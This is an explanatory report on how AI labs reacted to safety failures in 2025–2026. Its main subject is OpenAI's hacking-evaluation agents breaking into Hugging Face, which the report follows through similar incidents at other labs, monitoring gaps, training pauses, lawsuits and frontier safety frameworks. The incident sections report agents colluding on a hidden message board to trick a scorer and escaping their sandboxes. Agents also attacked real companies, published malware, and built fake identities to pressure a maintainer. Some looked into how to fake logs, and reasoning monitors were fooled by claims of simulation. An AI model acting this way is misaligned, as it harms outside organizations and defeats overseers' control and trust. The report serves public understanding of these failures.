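To find the teenagers among its users, a company has to examine the adults too. OpenAI's software estimates age from how and when people use their accounts, and an adult mistaken for a teenager can confirm their age with a selfie or an identity document. Altman acknowledged in September 2025 that asking adults for identification compromised their privacy, but thought protecting teenagers was worth it. Some adults disagreed, and Belanger's headline quotes users demanding that OpenAI "treat us like adults."

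Even a fairly accurate age-prediction system would inconvenience many adults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them under 18, and that the software correctly identifies 90 percent of the minors but mistakes 5 percent of the adults for minors. It would restrict 9 million minors and 4.5 million adults, and miss 1 million minors. One in three restricted users would be an adult, who would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. OpenAI applies the restrictions when it is unsure of a user's age, so it misses fewer minors but restricts more adults.

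Identity documents collected for age checks also attract thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that hackers who broke into a supplier might have obtained the ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal an age decision. An alert about self-harm could also violate a teenager's privacy by revealing something they have good reason to hide from a parent. OpenAI says it shares only what a parent or emergency worker needs to keep the teenager safe.

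### Telling the police

OpenAI said in September 2025 that it was still working out when to contact the police or emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. The question came up again, this time about violence against others, after an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent conversations, but had decided that the conversations did not show a credible, imminent threat and had not told the police.

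After the Wall Street Journal reported this, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer more cases and set up a direct contact with the national police. Other labs had reason to review their rules, because any of them could have such a user. They generally reserve the right to share data in an emergency, but rarely publish the threshold at which staff should call the police, so outsiders can't easily tell whether any of them lowered it after the shooting.

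## How other labs responded after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

It's much easier to see one lab learning from another in the response to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in than in the protections for teenagers, which labs had many outside reasons to adopt. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during an internal test. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar, and it said publicly that OpenAI's incident was the reason. It found three break-ins it hadn't known about. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their models too, but they probably learned of them from a contractor that all four labs had used.

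### The break-in

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the models without some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, to find the limit of the models' abilities. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Some of the tasks were impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that got stuck found a way to leave each other messages on OpenAI's internal systems, and then a way to get online.

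Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days investigating at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they reported that roughly 1,200 agents had used this improvised message board. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, whereas OpenAI's first account had said they wanted the answers.

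Most of the agents had already obtained the hidden answer by cheating, but believed the scorer would check how they got it. OpenAI's version didn't check, so the attack didn't raise their scores. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. A few declined, noting in their reasoning that it was clearly hacking.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams had noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed an internal service. When engineers rebuilt the service, they happened to erase the board, but the people in charge didn't know it existed, and by July 8 the agents had made another. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on July 20. The Decoder reported that by then at least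 a week had passed since the first problematic behavior, and Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and flags problems, but it wasn't running the software on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. Other labs could easily have had the same gap, since they also test hacking ability with safeguards reduced.

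Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI. The company could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They did not examine OpenAI's planned fixes, so the report can't be used to confirm the company's claims about them.

### Searches and disclosures

At first, outsiders complained that OpenAI had given too little detail for anyone to learn from. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology making this argument on July 24. Anthropic had started a retrospective review without those details, searching its own past records for a kind of failure first reported elsewhere.

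Anthropic's review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The company began the review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests that day, after seeing the first signs of a problem. It had identified three incidents by the next day and published them on July 30, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most damaging one, Claude Opus 4.7 accessed several hundred rows of data in a real company's database. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems during the roughly one hour it was online. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's web application. Anthropic could contact two of the three affected organizations at the time, and neither had noticed anything.

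Six runs were involved, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had generally reviewed only a sample of such records. If staff had checked a random 1 percent of these runs, they would have had about a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six. A full search was therefore much more likely than sampling to find the problem, and Anthropic ran one only after OpenAI's disclosure.

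In August, while collecting records for METR, Anthropic found a set of test runs that its full search had missed, including a fourth break-in from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts from training and testing. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other cases as severe. A lab that reports finding no incidents may have searched badly, and outsiders would have trouble telling.

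The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests labs' models, reported its own case on August 4. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code.

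AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, from an exercise that had begun three days earlier, so the discovery was not a direct result of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they hadn't escaped. Its audit of past tests, announced along with the incident, is closer to what Anthropic did.

On the same day, OpenAI (2026) disclosed another break-in, which had happened during tests by Irregular, an outside company that runs hacking exercises for AI labs. Irregular had also run the tests in which Claude attacked real companies. Meta disclosed a break-in on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta's model had also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests and exploited a weakness in another company's service. *Meta says its AI model hacked another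 company* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that Meta said it was investigating and would publish a report.

### Google and the labs that published no review

Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular had been running that test too. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the exercise used a fictional company with the same name as a real one, and that Gemini stopped once it recognized that the companies were real. Google said it had contacted the companies and worked with its testing partner on changes.

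Irregular said it had notified all the relevant labs in late July. Google confirmed the break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal reported them, so it had apparently known for about seven weeks. Neither Google nor Meta said how many records it had searched, or whether it had looked beyond the tests Irregular told it about.

xAI and the leading Chinese labs, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, do not appear to have published a review of this kind. They may have searched and found nothing, found something and kept quiet, or never looked. Irregular's notice doesn't help, because the four labs it has confirmed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic had encouraged other labs to carry out similar reviews, but it had no way to make them do so.

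OpenAI and Anthropic kept finding more episodes as they searched. By late September, they and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands, according to *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026). Most had no known real-world effect, and the total includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behavior. Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked."

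Transluce, an outside research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Education Department website. According to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), Anthropic had also disclosed by October 10 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July. The site marked the tip as spam.

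### What each organization changed

Searching spread faster than fixing. The table lists what each organization described in its public statements about these incidents.

| Organization | Search of past records | Testing | Monitoring | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, still under way in late September | More isolated test systems and tighter limits on internet access | Required for tests and training in which its most capable models use tools | METR and Redwood; the security company CrowdStrike |
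| Anthropic | 141,006 runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Paused hacking tests, strengthened isolation, wrote rules for outside testers | Software that blocks escape attempts as they happen | METR, for eight weeks or longer |
| AISI | Auditing past tests | Internet access only with a specific justification; checks that tasks are solvable | Being built to run during tests | Planned with METR |
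| Meta | Investigating its own case | No details | No details | No details |
| Google | No details | Worked with Irregular on its changes | No details | No details |

Anthropic said directly that OpenAI's incident had prompted one of its changes. Anthropic's own incidents had happened because someone left internet access open, so the obvious lesson was to check the settings. OpenAI's agents had instead broken out of a closed test system by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on August 31, 2026, Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's disclosure had shown it should also strengthen the test system itself. It moved its high-risk hacking tests to more robust isolation. None of the companies that added protections for teenagers had credited a competitor's failure in this way.

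Anthropic also tested a model in simulated scenarios based partly on the Hugging Face attack, after deliberately training it on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In these simulations, the model tended to break out of its test system and attack other systems. Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly in the same scenarios. Anthropic thanked OpenAI for publishing the details of the incident, which suggests that a lab can learn much more from a full report than from a headline.

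Much of Anthropic's security work began before the incident. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, described Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work as a response to the break-ins. Anthropic wrote in its own post that this effort began in April and that most teams had finished by early summer. The company had also frozen changes to its training tasks for about a month that spring.

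#### Whether the new monitoring would work

The most widespread change was live monitoring of tests, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all adopted or started building. OpenAI expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

刘 (2026) reported in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI estimated monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models use. A lab that skips monitoring can use that computing power for something else, which is the kind of advantage Askell and colleagues worried about.

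Monitoring also doesn't catch everything. Anthropic ran several monitors on the records of its incidents. The ones that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior, but a set that reads models' reasoning afterward would have missed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package, because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitors treated this as true. OpenAI says its reasoning monitors would have caught the Hugging Face attack, but a rival that copied OpenAI's approach could still miss an incident like Anthropic's.

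#### How close this came to a shared standard

Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The main ones are:

- No internet access by default, with a check before every test that the system is really closed.
- An attempt to escape from the test system, by the model itself and under close human supervision, before the real tests begin.
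- Confirmation that each task has a solution.
- Clear instructions on what the model may attack. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access," which may turn out to be false.
- Monitoring that can end a test if the model goes beyond its limits.

AISI reached similar conclusions about internet access, monitoring and solvable tasks. On August 4, OpenAI promised to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other labs to strengthen shared practices. It also said Irregular was writing a paper on safe testing. These are reasonable first steps toward a common standard, but the labs don't seem to have agreed on one by December. Google and Meta haven't said enough for outsiders to know whether they follow the same practices.

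### The shared contractor

In *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, Constantin (2026) argues that the break-ins disclosed by four labs were mostly one problem at one supplier, Irregular, rather than four separate failures. Irregular confirmed that the cases were part of the same issue. Its test systems had internet access, although the models were told there was none. A source told Axios that the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so the labs may share the blame.

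The four companies shared a supplier, Irregular, which explains why the same fault appeared at all of them and why their tests became safer at about the same time, once Irregular had repaired its systems. It doesn't explain AISI's incident or the Hugging Face attack, which happened on OpenAI's own systems. It also doesn't explain how anyone discovered the fault. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet access until Anthropic's review, although the earliest known break-in was about six months earlier.

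The dates suggest how the news traveled. Anthropic told Irregular on July 27, and Irregular told OpenAI on July 29. It notified the other labs at around the same time. OpenAI, Meta and Google therefore probably found out about these cases because Anthropic had gone looking, and Anthropic had gone looking because of OpenAI. (Irregular hasn't described this sequence publicly, so part of it is inference.)

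Of the four labs, only Anthropic clearly learned from a competitor's publicized failure. Meta and Google didn't have to draw any lesson from the Hugging Face attack themselves, because a contractor told them that their models had broken into real companies. Contractors may still be a useful way to spread safety information, since one that works for several labs can warn all of them about a fault, as NASA's confidential reporting system does for airlines. But a contractor can only warn labs about faults in its own tests.

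### Whether disclosure was easier after OpenAI had gone first

The other labs may have been willing to publish their cases because OpenAI had already received the harshest criticism. A lab that reports later can describe its incident as smaller, or as part of a problem that every lab has. Meta described its incident in the second way, saying its model had acted "in a manner similar to previously-reported instances with other companies." Anthropic commended OpenAI for its report and then listed how its own incidents differed.

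This probably did make disclosure easier, but Google's delay suggests that it was still difficult. Google could point to three other labs' announcements, yet it waited longer than any of them. Secrecy had also become harder, because Anthropic had to warn the companies that Claude had attacked, and Irregular and several competitors knew about the problem. If the story was likely to come out anyway, a company would do better to disclose it first.

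If disclosure had become less damaging to labs, that could explain why a lab published what it had found, but not why Anthropic searched in the first place or why it stopped its hacking tests a week before it announced anything.

Most of the break-ins that the public learned about between July 30 and September 18 had happened in the spring, and one in January. They became public because labs had begun to look for break-ins and disclose them, but someone following the headlines could have thought that AI systems had suddenly become much harder to control in August.

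### Anthropic's argument that its incidents were different

In its July 30 post, Anthropic said its incidents were "otherwise quite different" from OpenAI's. Anthropic had found its own incidents through a voluntary review. Claude had used a connection that was already open, while OpenAI's agents had broken out. Anthropic considered its cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, because Claude had been told it was in a simulation and arguably had reason to believe it. Anthropic's newest model had stopped when it recognized that the target was real.

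Anthropic searched before making this argument, so it wasn't using the argument as an excuse for doing nothing. But it withdrew part of the argument within weeks.

In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Its researchers had restarted the models from points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5 generally kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 responded better, proceeding much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

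Luck also played a part in the newest model stopping, since it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued a narrow task recklessly. OpenAI's agents had been similarly persistent.

In a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still did so roughly 30 percent of the time. Before doing anything harmful, the newer models wrote, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation, so it is unknown how well these rates apply to real systems.

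Some of the original distinctions between the Anthropic and OpenAI incidents still hold. Each Claude model worked alone, and Anthropic found no attempts to conceal evidence. In OpenAI's case, hundreds of agents worked together, and some researched how to fake the records of their own actions. A lab with only Anthropic's kind of problem could reduce it a lot by closing internet connections, but containing agents that organize themselves and find new ways out would take much more.

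### Pauses and calls to slow down

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The pause lasted two weeks for models OpenAI planned to release, and its largest planned training run stayed on hold after that. OpenAI acted partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. Some commenters online suspected the announcement was marketing and pointed out that outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a training run that is going badly.

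OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25. Five days earlier, an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which is a great improvement on July if that figure is right. It abandoned that training run and planned a new one with more safeguards. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites.

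By then the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's August 31 post said that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that only coordination between companies and governments can stop competitors from racing ahead of it. Anthropic wanted a lawful way to coordinate that outsiders could verify. President Trump rejected slowing American companies. He told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes," although he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers.

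Anthropic took its largest unilateral step on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

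Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so it doesn't count as a direct response to the Hugging Face break-in. The summer's events probably made the delay easier to justify.

The delay alone may not achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5 to 7 percent of its length. The estimate comes from a model and could be far off, but a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is still doing research and no other lab has to wait for it.

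### The lawsuits

Coordination would address that problem, but it carries a legal risk. On September 18, a group of chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that labs could discuss safety, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

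Public statements in favor of slowing down fall short of an agreement to do it, so the suit may well fail, but it could still discourage labs from making joint commitments. Antitrust law had already limited how the chemical industry could punish members of Responsible Care that ignored its rules. Most of the experts who answered a question for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted regulators to give guidance.

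The suit gives labs no obvious reason to avoid searching their own records or publishing what they find, because neither requires an agreement with a competitor. This may partly explain why record searches spread further than shared rules did.

California sued OpenAI on November 16. The state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). A court order would apply only to OpenAI, but if a court accepts that the July 2026 attack was foreseeable, other labs would struggle to argue that a similar attack in 2027 was unforeseeable. Each published incident report also makes that argument harder.

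### Which steps bind other companies

Most of the measures the labs adopted after July bind only the lab that adopted them, and only for as long as that lab chooses. OpenAI decides when its safeguards are good enough to resume training. Anthropic can shorten or extend its delay. Each lab's agreement with METR gives outsiders access to that lab's records for a limited time.

Anthropic's testing practices extend beyond the company because outside testers must meet its requirements before running its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. If a contractor such as Irregular applies the same practices to all its clients, they will also cover tests of models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, whether or not those labs would have adopted them. AISI's new rules likewise apply to any lab's models that the institute tests. But none of this covers tests that a lab runs itself, such as the one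 in which the Hugging Face attack began.

Imposing a duty on all large labs, beyond what existing incident-reporting laws require, would take new legislation. On July 23 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the government's orders. They cited the Hugging Face attack, but their draft was dated July 13, before the public knew about it, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The bill would also require developers to report some serious incidents, but only those outside structured testing, so OpenAI would not have had to report this one.

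## Safety policies written in advance, and what staff say drives change

The leading labs also have policies for dangers that have not yet made the news. These published policies, called frontier safety frameworks, set out which safeguards a lab must use when its models have certain dangerous capabilities. Anthropic wrote its framework in 2023, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI followed within a year and a half, mostly without a scandal prompting them. So labs can copy each other's safety practices without a publicized failure. When the labs later revised their frameworks, they cited competition, new laws and their own experience more often than incidents.

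### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example because one of the company's models recently reached its highest danger level. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For hacking, it works like this:

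1. OpenAI sets capability thresholds. A model is "High" if it can, for example, automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. It is "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.
2. OpenAI tests the model. The automated tests have preset scores that suggest a model may have reached a threshold, and staff can follow up with slower checks, such as asking outside experts to probe it. The tests use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because a skilled attacker might get around refusals.
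3. OpenAI applies the required safeguards. A High model needs security controls during development and protection against misuse before release. For a Critical model, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that are good enough.
4. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

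On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level. It began monitoring all use of Astra with software tools and required its strictest security for the model, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Some Astra training continued under these controls, while many other tasks stayed on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level.

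The framework seems to have had an effect, since OpenAI gave Astra's abilities as one of its two reasons for slowing down that summer. But the company had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in August it was still planning the rewrite. OpenAI followed its own rule about halting development only if its new controls were good enough for a Critical model, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

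It is also unclear who at OpenAI now does this work. In 2023 the company set up a Preparedness team to run the process. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

### How the idea spread

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea. The British government was also asking labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park that November. In its update for the summit, OpenAI announced the Preparedness team and said a framework would follow. It published the framework in December (OpenAI, 2025).

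Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, a few days before another summit, in Seoul. There, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta released one a week before the Paris summit and xAI released a draft as the summit opened, so the deadline explains their timing better than any incident does.

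Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for other labs' safety frameworks, writing that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones "within a few months" of its own. OpenAI took about three months, but Google DeepMind took eight, and both were also under pressure from governments. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework is better evidence of influence. In its footnotes, OpenAI says that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that its criteria for choosing which risks to track were partly informed by Meta's framework.

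Here OpenAI readily named two competitors whose ideas it had used, although labs rarely say that a competitor's failure changed their policy. Admitting that a rival's accident was a warning carries a legal risk that crediting a rival's idea does not.

Lawmakers then made the practice a requirement. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice for the EU's AI Act all call for large developers to write and publish safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research group in Oxford, describes the labs' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, two years after Anthropic's first policy.

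The scandal over Grok's sexualized images led EU negotiators to agree on a legal ban about four months after it peaked. The frameworks spread more slowly, but the leading American labs already had them when the laws arrived. The norm is weaker elsewhere. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Chinese companies Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek still had no published framework, although Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had promised one in Seoul.

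### What prompted the revisions

Anthropic and OpenAI usually explain why they revise their frameworks, so the explanations can be compared:

| Date | Change | Main reasons the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic makes its testing rules more flexible and adds a threshold for AI research ability | A year's experience, including small lapses |
| March and May 2025 | Anthropic clarifies its thresholds and narrows a security requirement | A clearer view of the likely threats |
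| April 2025 | OpenAI drops persuasion as a tracked risk and adds a clause about competitors | Stronger models, more frequent releases and experience across the industry |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors do | Other developers' behavior, unclear test results and slow government action |
| April to July 2026 | Anthropic makes four smaller revisions | Mostly clarity and outside review |
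| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes a separate framework for regulators | Laws in California and the EU |
| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability |

Only the last of these cites a publicized failure, and that failure was OpenAI's own. OpenAI described its new measures to reporters as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, and stressed that they were not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

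The lapses behind the October 2024 revision were minor, and Anthropic found them itself. For example, Anthropic (2026) says in a running history of its policy that it completed one round of tests three days late. The policy required tests every three months, and the company responded by extending the interval to six months. It said that rushing made the tests worse, which is reasonable, but the revision also shows that learning from a lapse can lead a lab to loosen a rule.

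The May 2025 change also made a rule easier to meet. Anthropic decided that one level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees trying to steal a model, and put that level into effect for the first time the same month. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that this kind of theft was not central to the dangers it was guarding against. The approaching deadline may also have influenced the decision.

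These histories are limited evidence. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, thirteen days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so it couldn't have mentioned the attack. Labs can also put what they learn into other documents, as Anthropic did that August when it published its new rules for hacking tests separately. At most, the histories show that neither company cited earlier scandals, such as sycophancy and teenagers' suicides, when revising its framework.

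### Clauses about competitors

Both companies' frameworks account for competitors' behavior. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

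Under the clause, a rival's failure could give OpenAI a reason to be less cautious. Suppose a competitor's model helps someone carry out a major cyberattack, and investigators find that it had hardly any safeguards. OpenAI would learn how dangerous such a model can be, but it would also have evidence for lowering its own requirements. In the game that Askell and colleagues described, a company usually has less reason to invest in safety when it expects its competitors not to. OpenAI must announce any change, so outsiders should at least know if it uses the clause.

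Two of Anthropic's clauses apply only to models that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of everyone else with such a model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the model is safe. If all its competitors with such models have strong protections, it will match or exceed those protections, delaying if necessary.

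Under another clause, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily to delay anything. This is close to a written duty to learn from rivals, but it covers only their successes. The policy did not require Anthropic to search its records after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

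### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. If Anthropic couldn't put those measures in place, it had to stop. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with a list of what it plans to do regardless of other companies and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it can't commit to alone.

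Anthropic gave several reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. The US government was also doing little about AI safety. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. RAND had described the highest level of model security, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible."

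Anthropic also gave competition as a reason for easing its safety restrictions. It argued that if one lab paused while others carried on, the least careful labs would set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead." Firstpost reported that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" to Business Insider.

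According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen." No lab had publicly failed in the way it described, so Anthropic was again acting in advance, but this time it was preparing for competitors' carelessness by loosening its own commitment.

According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the change closely thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that labs' safety commitments were worthless. Others might reasonably ask why a rival should keep a promise that Anthropic, the first to make it, could not keep.

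The new version does add some duties. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review it under certain conditions. At least 200 employees can read the full report, which makes it harder for the company to hide a problem from its own staff. In April Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought it appropriate, but that freedom gives competitors much less assurance than a promise to pause would.

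### The Future of Life Institute's findings

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. For the institute's index, a panel of seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators.

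Anthropic still got the highest overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. On safety frameworks alone, Anthropic got a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Among other things, the panel complained that there were too few numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-makers. It wanted OpenAI to stop its leadership from overriding the Safety Advisory Group. It could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without the executives' approval.

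The institute promotes its own views on AI, and its grades partly measure agreement with them. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff." But anyone can check the finding about pauses by comparing old and new versions of the policies. The finding clearly holds for Anthropic. It is less clear for OpenAI, which kept the rule about halting development of Critical models and added an exception for competitors' behavior.

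The companies mainly answer that pausing alone would not help. Anthropic made this argument in February, and by July it and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing together. The institute notes that this would take effect only if several companies in different countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. No company offered to go first. The panel considered evidence only up to June 3, before the Hugging Face attack, so the grades don't reflect the training pauses later that year.

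### Whether the frameworks covered the failures that made news

OpenAI's revised framework, published on April 15, 2025, did not cover sycophancy. Ten days later, the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The revision had removed persuasion from the tracked risks because it didn't meet the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would keep studying its models' "persuasive and relational capabilities," including effects on emotional well-being, but outside the framework. A model could therefore pass every test the framework required and still be dangerously agreeable, as happened with the GPT-4o update.

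The frameworks also don't cover a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, and Anthropic's policy deals with threats such as weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The bar is high so that everyday problems don't crowd out rare but enormous ones. Both companies handle harm to users under other policies, which changed after lawsuits and pressure from regulators while the frameworks stayed the same.

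OpenAI anticipated agents attacking outsiders better than it anticipated other failures. Its 2025 framework warned that a model with strong hacking skills might get around monitoring and sandboxes, the closed systems in which a lab runs it. This is close to what happened in July 2026. The framework also required protection against misbehaving models before large-scale use inside the company. But OpenAI acknowledged after the incident that its monitoring had not covered every test and training run in which models used tools.

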